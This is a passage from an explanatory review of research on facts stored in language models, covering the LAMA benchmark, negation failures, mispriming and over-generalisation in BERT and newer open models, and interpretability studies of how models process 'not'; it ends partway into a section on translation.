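# Negation and over-generalisation as failures of the facts stored in language models

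## How language models store facts and how the facts are tested

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Training on a very large collection of writing teaches a model grammar and many facts, so it can complete "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence" without looking anything up. A fact that a model can produce this way is a *stored fact*. Two kinds of error raise doubts about how firmly models hold such facts. A model may complete a sentence and its negation with the same answer, and it may apply a pattern that usually holds to an exception.

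### Predicting words

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model computes a probability for every token that could fill a given place in a real text. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual token more probable. A model can complete sentences about Dante's birthplace more accurately if its weights link his name to Florence, so the adjustments gradually build that link without anyone entering the fact by hand.

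A left-to-right model, such as those behind today's chatbots, predicts each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is then p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third, given the first two), and so on. A masked model instead fills a blank using the words on both sides. In "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", a masked model can use the date, which is unavailable to a left-to-right model because it comes after the blank. Researchers call a sentence with a blank a *cloze question*. The best-known masked model is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which much of the early work on stored facts used. Its larger version, BERT-large, has 340 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total.

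A model first gives each token a raw score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Papers often print the natural logarithm of the probability, the *log-probability*. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean the token is less likely. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested BERT-large with the cloze question "Adolphe Adam died in ___". The model gave "Paris" a log-probability of −0.5 and "London" one of −3.5. Raising e (about 2.718) to each value gives the probability. BERT-large therefore gave Paris, where Adam did die, a probability of e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61, or 61%, and London one of e^−3.5 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

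These are probabilities of words, and Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why one should not read them as probabilities of facts. Writers seldom mention what everyone takes for granted, such as that bananas are yellow, which is presumably why language models lean towards describing bananas as green. Writers are also sometimes wrong. Wagner and Abend imagine a model whose answers about the shape of the Earth follow a survey of American adults. Roughly one time in ten, it would state with full confidence that the Earth is flat. Likely text and true text overlap a good deal, which is why the Dante question can work. Petroni and colleagues found that the more probability BERT-large gave its first answer, the more often that answer was right. But training rewards the model for likely text, so the model learns facts only to the extent that the text is true and complete.

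### Where the facts sit

Modern language models, including BERT, are stacks of *layers*. For each token of the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called *activations*, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. The activations depend on the text, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information between token positions, and a feed-forward part processes each position separately.

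*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives a simplified account of how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A feed-forward layer combines the two names into a pattern of activations that represents the person. The weights respond to this pattern by adding others, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Another attention head carries the result to the last position, where "basketball" becomes the likely next word. On this account, the fact is stored in the weights, and the name only triggers its retrieval. Beckmann adds that the links a model forms in training can be wrong, and retrieval works the same way for those.

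This account is simplified, and models differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way? (2025)* traced stored facts mainly to early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but to early attention layers in Alibaba's Qwen family. Researchers also train small classifiers, called *classifier probes*, on a model's activations to look for a *truth direction* along which true and false statements separate.

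An experiment with small models suggests that language models learn general patterns before particular facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies, each giving six details such as birthplace, university and employer. They tested the models on new wordings, so that a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. The models first learned overall statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Progress then stalled, for longer when the data contained more people, while the attention heads developed the connections between a name and its details. The models then learned the facts about each person, and at the same time began to give overconfident answers about people who had never appeared in training. The main model had only 44 million weights and the biographies were far tidier than ordinary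 prose, so a large model may not learn in such distinct stages.

### From base model to assistant

A model trained only to predict text is a *base model*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat a base model as an estimate of how its training text is distributed. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they train it further on instructions paired with good responses and usually also reward it for responses that people prefer.

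Post-training changes what a model's output probabilities mean. In a base model, they approximate how writers would continue a text. An assistant is trained to give the best response, so, as Wagner and Abend point out, it should put nearly all its probability on its best answer, even if that answer has only a modest chance of being right. The results of a test that compares probabilities can therefore mean different things for base models and assistants.

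Post-training seems to leave stored facts where they were. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They replaced the activations at one position and layer at a time with those from "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded how far each replacement moved the model's output from false towards true. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, they mapped these effects by position and layer in the base and post-trained versions. The two versions' maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

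### The LAMA test

Programs that need facts have traditionally looked them up in a knowledge base, a database of triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Building one from text takes a chain of specialised programs, and often human annotators and a fixed list of permitted relations. Petroni and colleagues tested how much of this content language models already held. Their test, LAMA ("LAnguage Model Analysis"), turns facts from four sources into cloze (fill-in-the-blank) questions. For each relation in a knowledge base, they wrote a template such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. By their definition, a model "knows" a fact if it can fill the blank correctly. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate words, and every answer had to be a single token.

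| Source | Facts | Example | BERT-large's first answer right | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,527 | "Dante was born in ___" | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| T-REx (41 relations from Wikidata) | 34,039 | "iPod Touch is produced by ___" | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 11,458 | "Ravens can ___" | 19.2% | none |
| SQuAD (reading questions) | 305 | "The theory of relativity was developed by ___" | 17.4% | 37.5% |

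Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large on Google-RE and T-REx with a program that extracts triples from sentences. They gave the program sentences known to state the facts and generous help in matching names. BERT-large did about as well with no further training and no text to consult. On T-REx it ranked the right word among its top ten in around 60% of cases. It did best, at 74.5%, on relations that pair each subject with a single object, such as countries and capitals. A language model could also take questions in ordinary language about any relation, and it needed no annotators. Petroni and colleagues suggested that models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted from text, and researchers have studied the question in their title since.

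The scores are inconclusive. BERT-large's first answer was wrong on two-thirds of the T-REx questions, and always giving the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 22%. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together. But they regarded the scores as a lower bound, since rewording a question sometimes got the model to produce a fact that their template had missed.

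In *E-BERT (2019)*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze tested how much BERT relies on names to answer factual questions. They removed questions whose subject contains the answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch, and questions about people whose first or last name BERT associates with the answer. BERT-large scored 23.0% on the remaining Google-RE and T-REx questions, down from 30.6% on the full set, so part of its apparent knowledge came from clues in names. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion (2023)* also concluded that LAMA overestimates BERT's ability to predict facts.

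Newer tests check separately whether a fact is stored in a model's weights and whether the model can recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the name it had to supply, then either had it continue the text or asked for the name directly. If most of the model's answers to either task were right, they counted the fact as *encoded*. They counted a fact as *known* if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions, two of which asked in reverse, from the object to the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33% of them unless they reasoned before answering.

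### The two failures

An *affirmative and negated pair* consists of two questions or statements that differ only in a word such as "not". They differ in *polarity*, which is separate from truth. "Birds cannot fly" and "Stones cannot fly" are both negative, but only the second is true. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, made a negated version of LAMA and found that BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of 61% as the completion of "Birds can ___" and 74% as the completion of "Birds cannot ___". This is a *negation failure*, in which the model responds to the negated version by giving or preferring an answer that is right only for the affirmative one. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, report completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird" from much newer open models, and Yoon, Lim and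 colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, still describe large language models as unreliable on negation.

*Over-generalisation* means applying a pattern that usually holds to a case where it does not. Such a case is an *exception*, as penguins are to "birds fly". Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, use the example of surnames ending in "-kov", which often go with Russian birthplaces. A model that has learned this pattern may say that a Petkov born in Canada was born in Russia. Poerner and colleagues found that BERT made this kind of error with native languages. It correctly gave French for the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Both answers fit the sound of the name, so the correct one is weak evidence that BERT had stored anything about Marais.

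A model that simply doesn't know a fact may give a different answer each time it is asked. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The dates varied because a name gives no hint of a birthday. A model guessing a birthplace can give the same answer every time, because it can use the surname as a clue. For example, a model that doesn't know Petkov's birthplace may over-generalise from his surname and answer "Russia". Negation failure can occur even when the model has the relevant fact, as BERT-large completed the affirmative bird sentence correctly.

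Correcting the mistakes and half-truths in training text would stop a model from learning popular myths, but it would not eliminate these errors. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial data with no false statements, and the models still produced falsehoods. A frequent fact displaced a rarer one that shared most of its wording, an effect they call *knowledge overshadowing*. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un.

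Researchers disagree about what such errors show. Kassner and Schütze concluded that models answer mostly by shallow pattern matching rather than by recalling learned facts. Zhou and colleagues argue that some model components process negation correctly but are overridden by shortcuts in later layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false answers to generalisation itself, because the learning that lets a model apply common patterns to new cases also lets those patterns suppress rarer facts.

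## The view that models match patterns instead of knowing facts

Petroni and colleagues took BERT's LAMA scores as a sign that language models can memorise facts. Kassner and Schütze proposed instead that BERT mostly fills a blank with a word that often occurs near the subject. "Quran" and "religious" appear together in many texts, so BERT completes "Quran is a ___ text" with "religious". But it also completes "Quran is not a ___ text" with "religious". If "not" makes so little difference, BERT's correct answer for the first sentence may not come from a stored fact.

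According to *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), a model that answers based on how often a subject and object appear together ignores the words that link them. Such a model would tend to give the same city for "Dante was born in ___" and "Dante died in ___", although Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna. Negation is a useful test of this explanation because it reverses a statement's meaning but keeps the subject and nearly all the wording.

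### Negated LAMA

Kassner and Schütze negated LAMA's templates and questions by hand, producing sentences such as "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___". They used only the 2,996 statements from ConceptNet, the common-sense source, that were easy to negate. In total, they produced 42,867 negated sentences, each paired with its affirmative original.

They tested Transformer-XL, which predicts from left to right, two versions of ELMo (an older type of network), and the base and large versions of BERT. All five date from 2018 or 2019, so the results describe early models. But Yoon and colleagues found that, in 37 to 71% of cases, recent models still repeat a correct answer when the prompt is negated.

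Kassner and Schütze compared a model's predictions for each question and its negation in two ways. *Rank correlation* measures how similarly the model ranks all the candidate words, with 100% for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. *Overlap* is the percentage of pairs for which the model's first answer is the same. They read high values as failures because they assumed that the right answers to a question and its negation should not overlap, an assumption other researchers dispute. Each cell below gives the rank correlation and then the overlap, both in per cent.

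| Questions | Pairs | BERT-large | BERT-base | ELMo (larger version) | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace (Google-RE) | 2,937 | 88.3 / 20.1 | 89.3 / 11.2 | 96.0 / 22.9 | 92.8 / 47.1 |
| Birth date (Google-RE) | 1,825 | 56.8 / 0.3 | 70.4 / 0.1 | 90.7 / 7.5 | 87.8 / 21.9 |
| One-to-one relations, such as capitals (T-REx) | 937 | 47.2 / 22.7 | 71.5 / 35.7 | 93.0 / 56.5 | 89.7 / 88.7 |
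| Many-to-one relations (T-REx) | 20,006 | 84.8 / 45.0 | 87.4 / 52.1 | 96.3 / 89.4 | 90.6 / 46.6 |
| ConceptNet | 2,996 | 88.6 / 31.3 | 89.9 / 34.9 | 96.2 / 53.5 | 91.1 / 32.0 |
| SQuAD | 305 | 86.5 / 41.9 | 89.5 / 42.9 | 96.4 / 53.1 | 91.8 / 46.9 |

Most of the correlations exceed 85%. BERT did best, and its two lowest correlations have different causes. For capitals, some predictions were sensible. The top completions of "The capital of X is not ___" were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which writers use there far more often than the name of a wrong city. For birth dates, the negated wording hardly ever occurs in real text and the predictions were often nonsense, so a low correlation can mean that the model was confused as well as that it handled the negation correctly.

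BERT looks better on the overlap figures. BERT-large changed its first answer on more than half the pairs in every group except many-to-many relations, where it repeated 54.2% of its answers. The two measures can differ widely, although Kassner and Schütze say they agree very well. On places of death, Transformer-XL's rankings correlated at 85.8%, yet its first answer stayed the same in only 1.4% of cases. One likely reason is that the rankings include thousands of words that are poor answers with or without "not", which can keep the correlation high even if the first answer changes.

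Kassner and Schütze ran a check after a reviewer raised a similar doubt. For each question that BERT-large had answered correctly, such as where Einstein was born, they drew another with the same template and a different answer, such as where Newton was born. The predictions for two different people generally correlated significantly less than the predictions for one person with and without "not". Changing the subject therefore altered the ranking more than adding "not" did. This did not hold for birth dates or one-to-one relations, the two groups in which BERT-large had its lowest correlations. The check supports the claim that "not" usually had a weak effect, but it doesn't show that "not" had no effect.

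### Why no probability threshold works

A model might give the same first answer to both questions but be much less confident in its answer to the negated one. Kassner and Schütze found that probabilities were generally somewhat lower under negation, with clear exceptions. BERT-large gave "Plato" a log-probability of −1.5 (about 22%) as the completion of "Platonism is named after ___" and −0.24 (about 79%) for "Platonism is not named after ___". It was therefore more than three times as confident in the false sentence as in the true one.

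LAMA also gives a model no way to decline a question. Rejecting answers below a probability threshold would not fix this, because no single threshold separates the true answers from the false ones. Any threshold low enough to accept the true sentence about Plato, at 22%, would also accept the false one, at 79%. BERT-large gave "dog" a probability of 90% for "A beagle is a type of ___" and 82% for the negated version. A threshold of 85% would separate these two, but it would also reject "Birds can fly" at 61%, along with correct answers about Toyota at 25% and Paris at 10%.

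Kassner and Schütze trace the difficulty to a mismatch between facts and the way models represent sentences. Models represent "Newton was born in 1641" and "Newton was born in 1642" in nearly the same way, but only one of them can be true. Kassner and Schütze suggest that models might need new architectures to handle such sharp differences.

### Misleading words

Kassner and Schütze's second experiment borrowed from psychology, where *priming* means showing people one word to influence their response to the next. They put a wrong answer before a cloze question, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and called this *mispriming*. A person would ignore the stray word, but BERT-large gave "talk" a probability of 82% and "fly" only 8%.

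They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its precision started at 100%. There were four versions:

- **A** used a random word, as in "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___".
- **B** used the correct answer to a different question about the same relation, such as "Somalia?".
- **C** used one of BERT-large's own highly ranked wrong answers, such as "Prussia?", provided its probability was at least 30% lower than that of the right answer.
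- **D** was the same as C, with 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between the word and the question.

The table gives the fall in precision, in percentage points.

| Questions | Number | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace (Google-RE) | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| One-to-one relations (T-REx) | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Many-to-one relations (T-REx) | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
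| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| SQuAD | 51 | 33.3 | not tested | 68.6 | 60.8 |

With a plausible but wrong city placed before the prompt, BERT-large recalled only about two of the 386 birthplaces. Random words reduced recall much less, so an extra word alone does not explain the result. Kassner and Schütze suggested that BERT may mainly match the current text against similar training sentences and words it has just processed, and may not have learned knowledge at all.

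But a wrong answer after a misleading word does not show that the fact is missing. In seven of the eight examples of version C that Kassner and Schütze printed, the right answer was still among the top three. The layout of the text also matters. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) gave BERT-large passages about a different subject that contained a plausible wrong answer. Precision fell by 12.4 points when they joined the passage to the question, but by only 0.5 when they marked the two as separate segments. BERT's training had included judging whether one segment follows another, which may have helped it disregard irrelevant passages.

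Later work separates the effect of words in the prompt from the recall of facts. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that GPT-2 and Llama models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They then used questions about capital cities to look for the attention heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B. A distracting word rose from an average rank of about 1,757 to 37.5 when it appeared in the prompt, and fell back to about 1,290 when 36 of the model's 1,024 heads were switched off. The correct capital stayed in first place throughout, and the model still recalled other kinds of facts. In this model, at least, distraction and stored facts contribute separately to the answer, though BERT may work differently.

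### Learning negation from text

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handles negation poorly because negated sentences are much rarer than affirmative ones in its training text. BERT also learns to complete a sentence the way similar sentences continue. The sentence most similar to "Platonism is not named after ___" is likely to be affirmative, so completing both the same way gives a wrong answer.

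They trained BERT-base from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. The corpus described 200 invented subjects, in ten groups of 20, using ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad". Subjects in the same group had the same properties. If a subject was good, both "x is good" and "x is not bad" were true. The corpus included all the true affirmative and negated sentences for 70% of the subjects. For the other 30%, it included only the affirmative or only the negated ones, and BERT had to infer the rest.

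BERT's accuracy was 0.9 on sentences it had seen, whether affirmative or negated. On unseen sentences, accuracy was 0.2 for both kinds in the main results, but the paper's appendix describes it as levelling off around 0.5. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, because half the adjectives apply to each subject. On either figure, BERT had memorised the sentences without learning how "good" relates to "not bad".

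The researchers then trained BERT to label sentences as true or false, making the false ones by adding or removing "not". It classified every unseen sentence correctly. So BERT could learn the distinction, but had not learned it from predicting missing words. Unlike ordinary text, the labels explicitly show that adding "not" turns a true sentence into a false one. The perfect score does not show that BERT would now complete negated sentences correctly, because classifying a sentence is a different task from filling in a blank.

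The balanced corpus also counts against the simplest version of the rarity explanation, because negated sentences were as common as affirmative ones and BERT still failed to generalise. Negation is not rare in English either. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) reports that 22.6 to 29.9% of sentences in reviews, conversations and books contain a negation, counting words such as "impossible" and "deny" as well as "not". But the negation of any particular fact is rare. Writers often mention that Platonism is named after Plato, but have little reason to say who it is not named after.

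*What BERT is not* (2019) offers a related explanation. A model trained to predict words relies on whatever cues make the next word easiest to predict, and negation often gives no clear prediction. "A robin is a ___" narrows the options to a few words, while "A robin is not a ___" leaves thousands. Training therefore does little to teach the model what "not" implies.

### The follow-up on rules

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, tested whether BERT could learn logical rules and apply them to new facts. They trained it from scratch on artificial text, with a separate corpus for each of six rules. The negation corpus paired facts such as "Jupiter is big" with statements such as "Jupiter is not small". The training text included 90% of the conclusions that followed from a rule, and BERT had to predict the remaining 10%.

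BERT scored 98% on equivalence, where "can fly" means the same as "is able to fly", and 81% on implication, where being a mammal implies having hair. On negation it scored only 21% with a corpus of 1,000 attributes, but 91% when the researchers cut the number to 125. With fewer pairs of opposites, BERT could learn each pair separately from words that occurred together.

The researchers tested whether BERT had learned anything more general by adding attributes with no opposites and training it on random facts about them, some with "not" and some without. They then inserted or removed "not" in sentences from the training data. In 38% of cases, BERT tended to predict the same attribute with and without "not". They concluded that BERT can learn pairs of opposites from co-occurrence without acquiring a general concept of negation.

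BERT could score highly on a rule without having learned it correctly. It scored 98% on symmetry, the rule that if Barack is married to Michelle, then Michelle is married to Barack. But it treated almost every relation as symmetric, even those that followed no such rule in the training data. Models trained on ordinary text made a similar mistake when they completed "high is the same as ___" with "low", presumably because the two words often appear together.

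Another experiment in the same paper fits less well with the idea that BERT only matches patterns. The researchers trained a very small version of BERT on 800,000 random facts, each appearing between one and 100 times. It recalled about 80% of the most frequent facts and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times. Because the facts were random, the model could not have worked them out from a general pattern, so it must have stored links between particular names. Kassner and colleagues caution that their corpora and models were small and that real text contains many clues their artificial text lacked.

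### Does ignoring "not" mean lacking the fact?

The argument that a model lacks a fact because it ignores "not" depends partly on what counts as knowing. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted several philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Under the strictest, a model knows a statement only if the statement is true, the model believes it and everything that follows from it, and the model believes nothing that implies the opposite. If preferring "fly" in "Birds cannot ___" counts as believing that birds cannot fly, then under this definition BERT-large does not know that they can. Another definition requires only a true belief with some justification, so the contradiction does not settle whether BERT-large knows that birds can fly. LAMA's standard is looser still, since it requires only one correctly filled blank.

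Retraining experiments suggest that BERT's facts and its handling of negation are largely separate. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base on pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___" to make "soul" less likely in the blank. The penalty was −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted word. It is about 2.3 when p is 90% and 0.1 when p is 10%, so training most strongly discourages confident repetition. The training sentences came from Wikipedia, not from LAMA.

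Before this training, BERT-base gave the answer that the negation rules out on 21.4% of the negated T-REx questions. Afterwards it did so on 11.9%, while its precision on the affirmative questions stayed at about 29%. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, obtained a larger change by training BERT-base to tell whether a sentence was the actual next sentence in a text or a version of it with "not" added or removed. Its error rate on negated T-REx fell from 22.3% to 2.4%, and its precision on the affirmative questions fell only from 29.5% to 28.8%.

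Training on negation fixed BERT's errors without adding facts, which suggests that BERT had not ignored "not" because it lacked the facts. But the low error rates don't show that BERT learned to understand negation. As Rezaei and Blanco point out, a model could reach an error rate of zero by answering at random whenever it saw a negation. The affirmative answers that BERT still gave after retraining could also be based on co-occurrence.

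Better support for Kassner and Schütze comes from Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They taught Llama 3 and Gemma models invented facts, such as the capital of a country called Andoria, and measured a *negation ratio*:

negation ratio = p(answer, given the affirmative sentence) / p(answer, given the negated sentence)

Models trained on plain statements of the facts had negation ratios near 1, meaning that "not" made no difference, while models trained on short puzzles that gave the answer indirectly had much higher ratios. In one puzzle, for instance, Copperton is green, other cities are other colours, and Andoria's capital is green.

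Both versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered direct questions perfectly. But on questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, the version trained on plain statements scored 38.8% and the one trained on puzzles scored 92.5%. In this experiment, ignoring "not" was associated with knowledge that the model could repeat but often could not use.

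However, these models learned a few facts from a handful of templates, while a model's original training covers common facts in far more varied text. In that training, co-occurrence may be how a model learns a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that the more often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together in training text, the more likely models were to form a linear representation of the relation, a simple mapping from subject to object. Finding that an answer began as a co-occurrence is therefore not evidence that the model failed to learn the fact.

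The negation ratio also varies from fact to fact within BERT-large. It is 22% divided by 79%, or about 0.3, for "Plato" and about 0.8 for "fly". But BERT-large completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota" at 25%. "Toyota" was not among its top three answers to the negated version, and the third answer had a probability of 2.5%, so the ratio for that fact is at least 10. BERT-large clearly responded to "not" in one sentence and failed to in others, so its failures on negated LAMA cannot justify the same conclusion about every fact it appears to hold.

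## The view that models hold the right information and fail to use it

A model that repeats its answer under negation may have missed the "not", or it may have processed the "not" correctly and then lost the result before it produced a word. Zhou and colleagues argue that many errors arise in the second way, when a competing process in later layers pushes the output back towards the answer that would be right without "not". If so, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact. Researchers can test this explanation on open models by recording and changing the activations while the model processes a question.

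### Sensitivity and accuracy

Zhou and colleagues put each of 162 questions into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One pair was "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ___" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". Each prompt had one designated right answer, here "frog" and "dog". The researchers tested six open base models with roughly 7 billion weights each, and left out assistant models so that post-training would not affect the results.

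They then compared the logits, or raw scores, of the two answers at the end of each prompt. Let d be the difference between them:

d = logit(answer that is right with "not") − logit(answer that is right without "not")

In the example, d is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". It should be negative for the affirmative prompt and positive for the negated one. This gives three measures:

- affirmative accuracy = share of pairs in which d(affirmative) < 0
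- negated accuracy = share of pairs in which d(negated) > 0
- sensitivity = share of pairs in which d(negated) > d(affirmative)

*Sensitivity* measures whether adding "not" shifts the logits towards the correct answer, even if the final answer stays wrong. Suppose a model gives "frog" a logit of 14 and "dog" a logit of 8 on the affirmative prompt, so d, the "dog" logit minus the "frog" logit, is −6. On the negated prompt, "frog" falls to 12 and "dog" rises to 11, so d is −1. The pair counts as sensitive because d has risen by 5, but the answer is still wrong because "frog" has the higher logit. Adding "not" reduces "frog" from e^6 ≈ 403 times as likely as "dog" to e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

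Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.2% on affirmative prompts, 50.5% on negated prompts and 97.4% on sensitivity. It therefore got 49.5% of the negated prompts wrong but was insensitive to negation in only 2.6% of the pairs. So in at least 46.9% of the pairs, or about 304, the model moved in the right direction and still preferred the wrong answer, as in the invented case. The other models had similar results. All figures in the table are percentages except those in the last column.

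| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy with late attention restricted | Restriction starts at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
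| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

The choice of answers does not explain the result. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right answers for each prompt, negated accuracy rose by 4 to 8 points, and sensitivity rose to between 97.1 and 98.9%. When they replaced the answers with random words, the average shift was smaller than with the real answers in all 500 trials.

But sensitivity is an easy test to pass, because a change in d from −6 to −5.9 counts as much as one from −6 to +6. Part of the shift could also come from "indeed", which may strengthen "frog" in the affirmative prompt. High sensitivity shows that "not" has an effect in the right direction, but it doesn't show that the model has computed the right answer.

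A negated accuracy near 50% could also mean that the models were guessing. Zhou and colleagues checked this with versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of training. Negated accuracy dropped sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. Guessing would have kept it near 50% throughout, so the drop points to a systematic preference for the affirmative answer. The model was already sensitive to negation at an early stage.

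### Restricting late attention

Zhou and colleagues suspected the attention heads in later layers. A head gives each token in the text so far a weight, and carries information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, which add up to 1. Heads with nothing useful to carry tend to put most of their weight on the first token, a marker for the start of the text. In the six models, the first token and the current one already received 64 to 80% of the weight at the end of a prompt. Forcing a head to use only these two tokens should therefore switch it off without disrupting the model much. The experiment had four steps:

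1. Choose a starting layer, such as layer 17 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.
2. From that layer to the last, restrict attention to the first token and the current one. The position where the model forms its answer can then collect nothing more from words such as "not" and "amphibian".
3. Leave the feed-forward parts running, so that they can still process the information that has already arrived.
4. Measure accuracy, then repeat with every other starting layer.

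With the best starting layer, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. Its accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to the intact model's, so the restriction had not simply damaged its recall. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some of the heads they switched off were *shortcut attention heads*, which promote words associated with "amphibian" even when the prompt says "not an amphibian".

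In Llama, restricting attention in a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated inputs, while doing so around layer 17 increased it. Restricting attention in much later layers made little difference. The heads that help with negation are therefore only a few layers away from those that interfere with it.

These results show that late attention causes some of the errors, but the improvement is limited. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, and the restricted model still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. Zhou and colleagues also chose the best starting layer using the same prompts they report the score on, which probably inflates it a little. If the correct answer were always present before the late layers, removing the interference should produce a larger gain.

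### Building "not Y" and suppressing Y

Negation is harder to explain than ordinary recall. In "The Colosseum is in the country of ___", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each make "Italy" more likely, and the model can add up their effects. The word "not" favours no particular answer, and its effect depends on the phrase that follows, so the model has to process the two together.

Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might process negation, using prompts of the form "X that is not Y is ___". In *suppression*, the model promotes words related to X, such as the names of animals, and then lowers the scores of those with property Y, such as amphibians. In *construction*, the model builds a representation of "not Y" that promotes suitable words directly. For example, a representation of "not a gas" would promote "solid" and "liquid".

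They traced the process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Early attention heads carry information about "not" to the position of Y. By layer 4, a classifier probe could tell almost perfectly from the activations at that position whether the phrase was negated. In Llama, attention heads around layer 14 then carry the combined information to the end of the prompt. The researchers interpreted these heads' output using the *logit lens*, which converts it directly into scores for words. The output raised the score of "solid" when Y was "gas" and of "inland" when Y was "located near the ocean". When Y was "Europe", it lowered the scores of "Europeans" and "europe".

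Zhou and colleagues used another language model to look for words related to "not Y" among the ten words that each of nine middle layers promoted most. They found one in at least one layer for more than 80% of the prompts. Among the words with the lowest scores, they found one related to Y for more than 30% of the prompts. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14, where restricting attention had done the most harm. They conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

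The evidence that both mechanisms exist is stronger than the evidence about their relative importance. The percentages count prompts and do not measure how much each mechanism changed the answer. The standard for counting a prompt was also loose, since one related word out of 90 was enough. The researchers could seldom interpret the words that later components suppressed, so the count may understate how common suppression is.

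They partly succeeded in tracing the constructed representation to the final answer. They inspected roughly 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable components in the late feed-forward layers for eight of them. One of these components promoted "Windows" and ".exe" after a prompt for operating systems that are not open source.

### Registering "not" without recalling a fact

Translation provides clearer evidence that models register negation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found that six open models almost always preserve polarity when they translate a sentence. The researchers averaged the difference in activations across 150 pairs of sentences, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight", to get a direction in activation space that marks polarity rather than truth.

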